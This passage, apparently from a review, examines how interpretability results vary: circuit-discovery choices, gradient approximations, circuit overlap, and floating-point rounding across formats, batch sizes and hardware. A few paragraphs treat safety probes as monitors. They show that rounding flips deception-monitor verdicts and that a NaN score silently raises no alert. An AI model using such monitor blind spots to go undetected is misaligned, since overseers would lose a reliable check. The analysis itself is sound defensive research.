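| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Name movers are central to the circuit because they copy the answer into the output, yet no row contains more than one of the three name movers. None of the four settings found more than eight of the 13 heads. The two corruptions selected different heads under both metrics. With swapped words, the probability metric also missed one of the negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. This metric is poor at detecting such heads because the right answer's probability is often already low in the corrupted run and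 has little room to fall.

Noise also made one head appear harmful, although earlier evidence suggested that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda found that this head normally attends to the first mention of a repeated name, but mostly stopped doing so when it received noisy embeddings. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that ordinary text never produces, but describe their evidence for this as tentative.

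The choice of corruption also affected the evidence for a well-known claim about where models store facts. Patching groups of five neighbouring layers in the larger GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but no clear peak with swapped words. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, however, swapping words gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference, but they don't conclude that the noise result is false.

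### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a finished circuit, researchers usually replace everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, a score called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues replaced whole components with averages at particular token positions, and reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test on the same circuit with other settings. Patching edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% at the specified positions. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did patching every position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

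A circuit's score, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that it recovers, can also depend on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they calculated the percentages first, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

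*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that extreme scores like these are mostly harmless. The score divides by the size of the full model's behaviour, so when the model's outputs for the two answers are nearly equal, a small error by the circuit becomes a huge percentage. This explains the outliers, but not why the median changes when researchers patch edges or use another corruption.

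The choice of corruption can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer with known workings, compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the circuit doesn't need the edge, but replacing it with zeros removes the position, so the circuit does need it. An earlier study had run three circuit-finding algorithms with the first kind of replacement but scored them against the zero-replacement circuit, and all three seemed to miss edges. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit for the matching replacement, which all three found perfectly.

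Later tests on larger models also found that a circuit can score high with one replacement for the activations outside it and low with another. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuits for twelve combinations of model and task all scored at least 0.91 on a patching test. When zeros replaced the rest of the model, scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on IOI. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used corrupted-prompt patches to find circuits for completing Python documentation. When averages replaced the other activations, these circuits scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

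*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get by replacing activations with ones from other prompts than with averages, but that the resulting circuits were less satisfying. A researcher who picks the type of replacement that gives the best score may therefore be picking the most lenient test.

### Estimating effects with gradients

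Patching every edge separately is expensive. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost at two runs of the model per edge and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. Most automated searches therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all the edges from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

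$$S_{\text{EAP}}(e) = \big(a_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - a_e(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_e}$$

Here $a_e$ is the activation on edge $e$, $x$ and $x_{\text{corr}}$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, and $M$ is the metric. The formula assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from the clean activation to the corrupted one.

EAP can miss an edge that affects the metric, as it does in the toy network from the first section, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$. With a clean activation of 2 and a corrupted one of 0, patching changes the metric by −1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

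EAP-IG gets the correct −1 by averaging gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. Integrated gradients averages in the same way, and both methods have a setting for the number of steps. One version of EAP-IG moves the input from clean to corrupted, and another moves the internal activations. A related method needs less compute because it averages the gradients at only the two ends.

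Wu and colleagues prove that the version that moves the input can still rank edges wrongly. Suppose the input $x$ rises from 0 to 1 and the metric adds up two branches. One edge carries $x^2$, which later layers square, so it contributes 1 by the end. The other carries $x$, which later layers multiply by 0.8, so it contributes 0.8. EAP-IG gives the first edge 0.67 and the second 0.8, which reverses their order. This happens because EAP-IG weights every step equally, although $x^2$ changes slowly at first and quickly later. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changed during that step, which gives the correct values of 1 and 0.8 here. On several models and tasks, drawing a new sample of prompts changed CEAP's circuits less than EAP-IG's, or about as much.

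Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores and usually remove any that no longer connect to the rest. This pruning can magnify small errors in the scores. If the cutoff falls between scores of 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny change in either can change which edge is kept.

### New samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, where the model must complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

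In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When the effects were estimated with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The gradient approximation therefore added noise to effects that already differed from prompt to prompt.

These figures describe single prompts, and averaging over prompts reduces the uncertainty. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has an uncertainty of about 10%. That is accurate enough to keep an edge with a large effect, but not to decide which edges near the cutoff to keep. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove bias in the approximation.

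They then ran the whole search on different sets of prompts. For each combination of model and task, they made 100 datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original dataset so that some appear several times and others not at all. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

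| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

These differences come from changing the data while keeping the method the same, so they are not implementation variance. The bootstrap average covers eight combinations of model and task. It falls to 0.50 without GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the circuit was a single edge and the overlap was 1.00. The paraphrase average of 0.80 covers only five of the eight combinations, and the bootstrap average for those five is 0.43. The gap between the two methods of changing the data is therefore wider on matching combinations than in the overall averages.

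Méloux and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording while individual edges vary with the sample, but the data don't establish this. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap circuits had an error of 0.66, against 0.15 with newly generated prompts. Circuits found on the fixed dataset also had errors of 0.59 to 0.77, so resampling probably didn't cause the high error, and the original and generated prompts may differ in some other way. Greater-Than is a fairer comparison because the errors are similar. On that task, the same model's circuits had an overlap of 0.42 under the bootstrap and 0.64 with paraphrases.

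Other projects report more stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0 across three random seeds and different subsets of the data. *CircuitKIT* found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds, but its circuits consist of whole components, and a model has far fewer components than edges. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in an image model became steadily more stable as the dataset grew, as expected if part of the variation comes from sampling.

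### Changes of method

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. For each model and task they tried up to eight configurations and compared every circuit with a typical one, the "median circuit". The sizes and Jaccard indices are enough to work out how many edges two circuits share:

| Model and task | Circuit | Median circuit | Shared edges | Jaccard index | Errors |
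|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | EAP-IG, median, corrupted-prompt patch: 10 edges | EAP-IG, sum, average activation: 28 edges | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 and 0.19 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | EAP-IG, sum, corrupted-prompt patch: 16 edges | The same 28 edges | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 and 0.19 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | Gradients at the two ends: 9 edges | EAP-IG: 6 edges | 1 | 0.071 | 0.69 and 0.69 |
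| Llama, IOI | Gradients at the two ends: 448 edges | EAP-IG: 7 edges | 7 | 0.016 | 0.59 and 0.65 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | EAP: 12 edges | EAP-IG: 20 edges | 9 | 0.391 | 0.10 and 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | EAP-IG on activations: 5 edges | EAP-IG: 20 edges | 1 | 0.042 | 0.10 and 0.11 |

A low Jaccard index can mean that two circuits disagree, or only that one is much bigger. The smallest index in the table, 0.016, comes from a circuit that contains every edge of the one it's compared with. The index of 0.086 compares circuits of 10 and 28 edges, so it could not have exceeded 0.36. Those circuits also differ in two settings, the replacement activation and the way of combining scores (median instead of sum). When only the replacement activation changed, all 16 edges of the new circuit were among the original 28.

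The index is also more sensitive to small differences when circuits are small. If each of two circuits has one edge that the other lacks, they score 0.82 when both have ten edges but 0.50 when both have three. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The Llama circuits for IOI raise a more basic problem because they often give different answers from the full model. The six-edge median circuit turned up under two configurations. Its error was 0.69 when activations from corrupted prompts replaced the rest of the model and 0.82 when average activations did, which means that it gave a different answer from the full model on 69% and 82% of prompts. If two circuits both fail to reproduce a behaviour, their lack of overlap is weak evidence about whether good circuits for it would overlap.

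The results for GPT-2 small on IOI are better evidence, because the circuits there have errors of only 0.10 to 0.14. Taking the median instead of the sum left the circuit unchanged, and so did using average activations. Changing the gradient estimate reduced the overlap to 0.391 or 0.042. Those estimates are all meant to approximate the same patching effect, so at least some of the disagreement is approximation error. A developer could check this by running exact patching on the edges where the estimates disagree, which is practical for a few dozen edges.

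In another experiment, they corrupted prompts with random noise at nine strengths and found that overlap varied most at a strength of about 0.2. They also varied many settings together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and collected 330 circuits. Only seven edges appeared in over 80% of them. However, the 330 circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, so the searches consistently selected edges from a small part of the network.

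### A grid of 15,840 settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether such differences would change a written conclusion. Mahale used GPT-2 small on IOI and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The experiment varied the discovery objective, replacement activation, corruption, metric, size cutoff, prompt format and random sample of prompts, with every option taken from published code. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 gave a circuit.

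Code then turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers it mainly used and how large it was. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and the two statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

Circuit size explains much of this. About a third of the circuits had ten edges and over a quarter had 10,000. A ten-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.001 with a 10,000-edge one, and such pairs make up about 18% of the total. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the conclusion, it still changed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The search therefore gives some real information about where the behaviour is, but a reader who saw only one circuit would have good reason to doubt the layer given in the conclusion.

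The grid also separates the effect of sampling from the effect of method. Using the same sample of prompts for every circuit would have lowered the 73% figure by only 0.1 percentage points, while using the same metric would have lowered it to 59%. These broad statements evidently change little with the sample, even if individual edges do. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the surviving circuits came from a single metric.

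### Do different circuits express one mechanism?

Two circuits can both reproduce a network's behaviour exactly without sharing any parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose output always equals $x_2$. The network combines its parts with XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. One part computes $x_2$ directly. Another computes $x_1$ and a third computes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and combining those two also gives $x_2$. The first part alone and the other two together are both perfect circuits, and nothing can be removed from either, yet their Jaccard index is zero. Researchers call this non-identifiability, because no amount of data on the network's behaviour could determine which one is the circuit.

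Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar case in GPT-2. They searched for one IOI circuit, then for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both produced the right name every time, even when everything else was replaced with zeros. Circuits that work very well can therefore overlap very little. But the search was designed to find such a pair, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary search would return circuits this different.

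It is also unclear whether the full model uses both circuits. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or the thousands of other edges interfere. Either way, a circuit that works alone may not work the same way inside the full model.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task where the model copies a token from an earlier sequence, using prompts with either rare or common tokens. Average overlap between circuits ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across models. Circuits from repeated searches on similar tokens differed from each other almost as much as rare-token circuits differed from common-token ones.

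They then tested each circuit on the other kinds of prompt. Edges that seemed specific to one token frequency improved accuracy on the other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small networks that did use different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. These results are good evidence that low overlap between circuits doesn't by itself show that a model uses several mechanisms.

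The reply applies best to variation in the prompts, which they mainly tested. Their circuits contained hundreds or thousands of edges and mostly performed well, unlike many of the tiny Llama circuits. A shared mechanism can't explain differences between circuits that don't perform the task. In the larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from their slower search, which tests edges by patching, recovered 79% to 99%.

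The way a circuit is scored can also hide such failures. If a researcher keeps every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges, information passes through connections that aren't part of the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra edges raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Mahale disputes that the circuits in the grid share one mechanism, because they answered different prompts correctly. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accuracy rose from 51% to 95% with circuit size, so the smallest circuits were close to guessing between two names, and guesses don't agree beyond chance. The most accurate circuits agreed on 92% of prompts. Their kappa was also low, but that could happen if each approximated the same mechanism and made a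 few unrelated mistakes.

Rewording a prompt may still change which parts of a model process it. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues infer that there may be no single circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways. The earlier experiment found high overlap across paraphrases, but it averaged over many prompts and didn't paraphrase this task, so the two results are compatible. Showing that the two groups compute differently would require running each circuit on the other group's prompts, a kind of test that Makou and colleagues ran.

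For some purposes the exact edges don't matter. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits found from two samples of examples had average edge overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. Each vector averages over many features, so swapping a few edges has little effect. A developer could accept that variation when trying to reduce a behaviour, but not when reporting that a particular head plays no part in it.

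### Different questions, and a range of answers

Miller and colleagues argue that the way activations are corrupted is part of what defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros finds a circuit that includes the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences finds a circuit that only picks which name. On this view, the two circuits perform different tasks, and both can be correct.

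This explains many differences between corruptions, but disagreement between EAP and exact patching with the same prompts and metric, or between two random samples from the same source, is estimation error.

Another response is to require a circuit to work for many replacements at once. Hadad and colleagues prove such a property with a verifier, software that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output. For a given input $x$, they require

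$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ in a chosen range}$$

where $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit, $\alpha$ is the set of activations that replaces everything outside it, and $\delta$ is the largest difference they will accept. The range contains every set of activations that the rest of the network could produce as its own input varies within a region. A sampling test would try a few of these, while the proof covers all of them. In their experiments on image classifiers, even minute changes could break circuits that had passed a sampling test.

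*Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to make the circuit itself stable. It ran its procedure 40 times with different random seeds on each of 100 classes of photographs, and the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.973. That is far above the bootstrap results for language models, but only the seed changed between runs, so the result doesn't show that another corruption would give the same circuit.

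A certificate for a range of patches still depends on the range and on $\delta$. If the range comes from small changes to a photograph, it may not include setting every activation outside the circuit to zero, because no photograph in the region would produce those values. A circuit could then have a valid certificate and still fail a test that sets those activations to zero.

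## Measurements of precision, batch size and hardware

Two runs of an interpretability method can give different numbers even with the same code, prompts and settings, because rounding varies with the number format, the hardware and the batch size.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The exponent bits set how large or small the number can be, and the fraction bits set its precision. Language models often run in fp32, which uses 32 bits, or in fp16 or bf16 (short for bfloat16), which use 16. The bf16 format covers nearly the same range as fp32 but keeps far fewer digits.

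*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of addition can change the result, using the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. The next bf16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027.

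| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest number | Total, small numbers first | Total, 1 + 0.0016 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | About 3 × 10³⁸ | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 | 1.0039 | 1.0049 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | About 3 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 | 1 |

The order of operations can matter in fp32 too, but the errors are much smaller. For example, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ only in the last two bits.

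A single activation can be the sum of thousands of products. A graphics card splits this sum into groups, adds up the groups in parallel, and then combines the subtotals. The low-level program that does this, called a kernel, may choose the number of groups based on the batch size. With few inputs, it can split each sum into more groups so that no part of the card sits idle. For example, it might add eight numbers as four groups of two in a small batch and as two groups of four in a large one, and rounding can make the two totals differ.

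On a shared server, the batch depends on what other users send. Varying batch size is the largest source of non-repeatable output, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a program for serving language models, and its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems changed.

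Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because the variation doesn't come from random numbers. PyTorch's documentation warns that identical inputs can give different results on a CPU and a GPU, or in two PyTorch releases. PyTorch's deterministic setting makes repeated runs match only when the batch has the same shape.

### Khatri's experiment with probes

Khatri tested whether rounding changes probes' classifications in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive and whether a text message was spam. Khatri ran each model in all three formats at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, for nine configurations per model. In each configuration, Khatri saved activations from four layers at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with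 the highest score.

Khatri then trained three kinds of probe, from a linear classifier to a small network with three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe on activations saved at batch size 4 in one format, and discarded 96 of the 864 probes because Gemma failed in fp16. Khatri tested the other 768 on activations from every usable configuration of the same model. For activations at the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

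Khatri also compared individual verdicts between pairs of runs. This part covered only the probes that read the final layer and had trained on fp32 activations, 72 of the 768. The table pools 174 pairs of runs that differed in batch size, format or both. It splits the examples by whether the two runs generated the same recorded tokens, and this split applies even to the prompt, which was identical in both runs:

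| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Where the recorded text matched | Where it differed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.076% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because new mistakes cancel out corrections. At the 20th token, about 28 verdicts in every 1,000 changed, but accuracy moved by only about three in 1,000, so about 12 corrections must have cancelled 12 new mistakes. The numbers of changes in each direction were also similar, with 6,671 verdicts going from negative to positive and 6,813 from positive to negative. A company that tracked only its probe's accuracy or total number of alerts would therefore see little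 difference, even though some of the alerts would be about different messages.

At these rates, if a monitor read a million prompts, about 760 of its verdicts would change under another configuration, or about 28,000 if it read the 20th generated token. These figures only illustrate scale, because the rates average over many kinds of change. With bf16 throughout and only the batch size varying, Khatri's rates give about 1,400 and 36,000. With fp32 throughout, they give zero, since none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

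### How rounding changes the text

The flip rate rises during generation mostly because the generated text changes. By the 20th token, about a fifth of the examples had differed in at least one recorded token, and these examples accounted for about 96% of the changed verdicts. Where the recorded tokens matched, the flip rate during generation stayed between 0.12% and 0.15%. Some of these remaining flips may also come from changed text, because Khatri recorded tokens at only four positions and could have missed differences between those positions.

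Text diverges when two candidate tokens have nearly the same score. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, a single rounding step for bf16 numbers of that size. This put another token ahead, so the model continued a different text from then on. The prompt was the same each time and the batch size was one, so batch size isn't the only cause. The runs became identical once Qi and colleagues turned off one attention kernel.

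In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of Khatri's examples but only 0.14% of probe classifications at the prompt. Generated tokens are more likely to change because the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens and the top two often have similar scores, whereas a probe has only two classes and most examples are far from the boundary between them.

| What changed between runs | Different token at position 20 | Verdicts changed at the prompt | Verdicts changed at token 20 |
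|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| Format, fp32 to bf16 | 31.7% | 0.117% | 4.37% |

Once the text had diverged, the flip rate was between 12.5% and 15.8% for every kind of change. The format mainly affects how often the text diverges. In the two larger models, changing the batch size moved activations about eight times as much in bf16 as in fp16. That fits the three extra fraction bits in fp16, which make its rounding steps eight times smaller.

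In this experiment, one of the two verdicts had to be wrong whenever they differed, because whether a message is spam doesn't depend on what the model writes afterwards. But a monitor that checks the model's own answer for deception should give different verdicts if rounding leads the model to answer honestly in one run and deceptively in another. The 12.9% figure therefore can't serve as an error rate for that kind of monitor.

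### The failure of Gemma in fp16

The largest number that fp16 can store is 65,504, and some of Gemma's activations exceed it. They become infinite, and further arithmetic on them produces "not a number" (NaN), a marker for an undefined result. In Khatri's fp16 runs, every activation from the three deeper layers was NaN, and so was every token score. bf16 is less precise than fp16, but it avoids this problem because its extra exponent bits let it store larger numbers.

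Khatri noticed the failure and excluded those runs, but a deployed monitor might not report it. Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, checking whether NaN is greater than a threshold always gives "false", so a program that raises an alarm when the probe's score exceeds a threshold would not raise one for a NaN score. The developer needs a separate check for NaN.

### What limits Khatri's results

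Khatri ran the two 8-billion-parameter models in fp32 on an A100 because they didn't fit on the L4 graphics card in that format. For these models, any comparison between fp32 and a 16-bit format also compares different cards, so the experiment can't separate the effects of card and format. Among pairs of runs on the same card, 0.088% of prompt verdicts changed, close to the overall 0.076%, so the main result doesn't depend on this confound.

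The perfect result for fp32 also depends on the hardware and software. On the A100, almost all of the Llama and Qwen prompt activations were identical to the last bit at every batch size. Gemma's fp32 activations on the L4 differed slightly, but not enough to change any verdict.

Khatri's batches were small for a commercial service, and both tasks were fairly easy. Safety probes often have to keep false alarms very low on harder examples, where more scores would fall near the threshold, so Khatri expects them to be more sensitive to these changes. Each probe was trained only once, so it isn't clear whether a change of 0.47 points is larger than the effect of a new training seed. All the runs used the same software environment, so they don't test whether probes reproduce in a different one.

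### Rounding in attribution scores

The tangermeme comparison from the section on software libraries also measured rounding error in DeepLIFT/SHAP, an attribution method. The developer ran it on the DNA model's count output with the same 20 references, changing only the hardware and the number format. Without rounding, the convergence delta would be exactly zero.

| Format | Processor | Graphics card |
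|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Up to 0.00000018 | 0.000005 to 0.000095 |
| 64-bit (double precision) | Below 0.000000000000001 | Below 0.000000000000001 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the typical delta was several hundred times larger on the graphics card. The developer suspects the order of addition but isn't sure. Another possible cause is TF32, a faster mode that keeps only 10 fraction bits. PyTorch uses it by default for convolutions on recent NVIDIA cards. TF32 doesn't apply to 64-bit arithmetic, where the gap disappeared, so this explanation would fit, but the developer didn't test it.

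The attributions showed no systematic difference between the CPU and the GPU. Even the largest delta was far smaller than the 0.66 to 1.40 that an unregistered layer caused in the same test. Double precision can help distinguish rounding error from a coding fault, because it shrinks only a delta that comes from rounding. It takes longer to run, but a researcher only needs to check a few examples.

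### Longer answers and other software

Khatri's models generated only 20 tokens, while reasoning models can write thousands before they answer. Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding to test four language models, two of them reasoning models, on 12 set-ups covering every combination of two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, more than 90% of answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point across the set-ups in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

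The same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a maths competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in bf16 and zero in fp32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the bf16 deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points, even though most of the answers had diverged. Khatri's probes similarly had a stable average despite many individual changes.

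A probe applied to the end of a long bf16 answer will therefore often receive different text in each run. Neither study measured the flip rate there, but it could be well above the 2.8% that Khatri found at token 20.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at token probabilities instead of the finished text. They tested four models on several NVIDIA cards and a Huawei one, and the size of the variation was similar for all of them. Rounding had a significant effect on probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but a much smaller one on those close to 0 or 1. They suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how unstable a model's text will be, since it shows how often the token probabilities were far from 0 and 1.

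Changing the inference engine, the software that runs the model, can have a larger effect, but rounding explains only part of it. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with a reference library. It kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, and used fp16, greedy decoding and one input at a time. A DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% on school maths problems with the reference library and 61.9% with the engine Ollama.

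Pape and colleagues traced much of this 16.6-point gap to hidden defaults. Ollama penalized the model for repeating words, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added a start-of-sequence token to a prompt they had already formatted, and removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points. An unexpected start token can also make a researcher patch the wrong word, so the same default could distort activation patching results.

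Some differences remained after Pape and colleagues matched these defaults. On a science test with 198 questions, turning off the reuse of stored calculations from earlier prompts changed the DeepSeek model's score in Ollama by 3.5 points, a net change of seven answers. No single numerical shortcut consistently raised or lowered scores. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) attributes roughly 39% of the variability that users see with default settings to the choice of software. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of rounding either.

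In an interpretability study, a researcher can find a hidden default by printing the exact tokens and generation settings, but can detect the effect of rounding only by repeating the run with another batch size or numerical format.

### Patching scores near a cutoff

These experiments tested probes, attribution scores and generated text, but not activation patching. Patching may be more sensitive to rounding than probes are, because a patching score is a small difference between two large numbers. Researchers also often keep only the components or edges whose scores exceed a cutoff, so rounding could change which ones they keep.

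Suppose a model gives the right answer a raw score of about 20, and an attention head adds 0.05 to it. Between 16 and 32, bf16 can store only multiples of 0.125. If the model stores its output scores in bf16, the head's effect on a single prompt will usually be measured as 0 or 0.125. With a cutoff of 0.1, the head would count as part of the circuit only if the measured effect is 0.125. Converting the scores to fp32 afterwards wouldn't recover the lost digits.

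Averaging over several hundred prompts should remove much of this error, because the scores will round up on some prompts and down on others. The remaining error may still matter for edges very close to the cutoff. Edge attribution patching has a similar weakness, since it subtracts one run's activations from another's and the difference may be only a few rounding steps.

A direct test would repeat one circuit search on the same prompts, changing only the batch size or numerical format, and count how many edges cross the cutoff. Comparing that count with the number that cross with a new sample of prompts would show whether rounding matters in practice. Until someone runs this test on a given model, researchers can run their final patching experiments in fp32 and report how far each important score is from the cutoff.

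### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A batch-invariant kernel always adds the numbers for a given input in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab released a set of these kernels in 2025, and LMSYS describes how SGLang adopted them. In one test, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while its deterministic mode produced one.

The fixed order makes the model slower because the kernel can no longer adapt to the load. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for two types of attention kernel and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Xin and colleagues found much larger slowdowns on larger models spread over four graphics cards. The time per generated token was up to 6.3 times normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and up to 10.3 times normal in that of vLLM, another serving program. A request that needs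 repeatable output can also slow down other users' requests. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels.

Newer methods are faster. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving program switches between them depending on the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the relevant choices in advance, which reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal.

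Another approach keeps the batch shape constant, so ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order. *CoRun* (2026) does this with padding. BlockLock, the system from Qi and colleagues, gives each protected prompt a row of fixed length in a batch of fixed size. One version took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, but its guarantee doesn't extend to a different batch size.

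Running everything in fp32 is simpler, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles both memory use and running time compared with bf16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full fp32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

A commercial service may reject this overhead, but a researcher checking a few thousand prompts can usually accept it. For monitors that read generated text, Khatri also suggests an option with less overhead: running the finished text through the model again under a fixed configuration before applying the probe. Two auditors with the same transcript should then get the same verdict, although rounding can still affect what the model originally wrote.

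Batch-invariant kernels make rounding errors repeatable but don't reduce them. For the sum at the start of this section, a bf16 kernel that always starts with 1 + 0.0016 will give 1 every time, although the true total is 1.0043. Similarly, a patching score could land on the wrong side of a cutoff in every run. Repeating the run wouldn't reveal the error, but comparing the result with an fp32 run could.

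## Attempts to reproduce published findings

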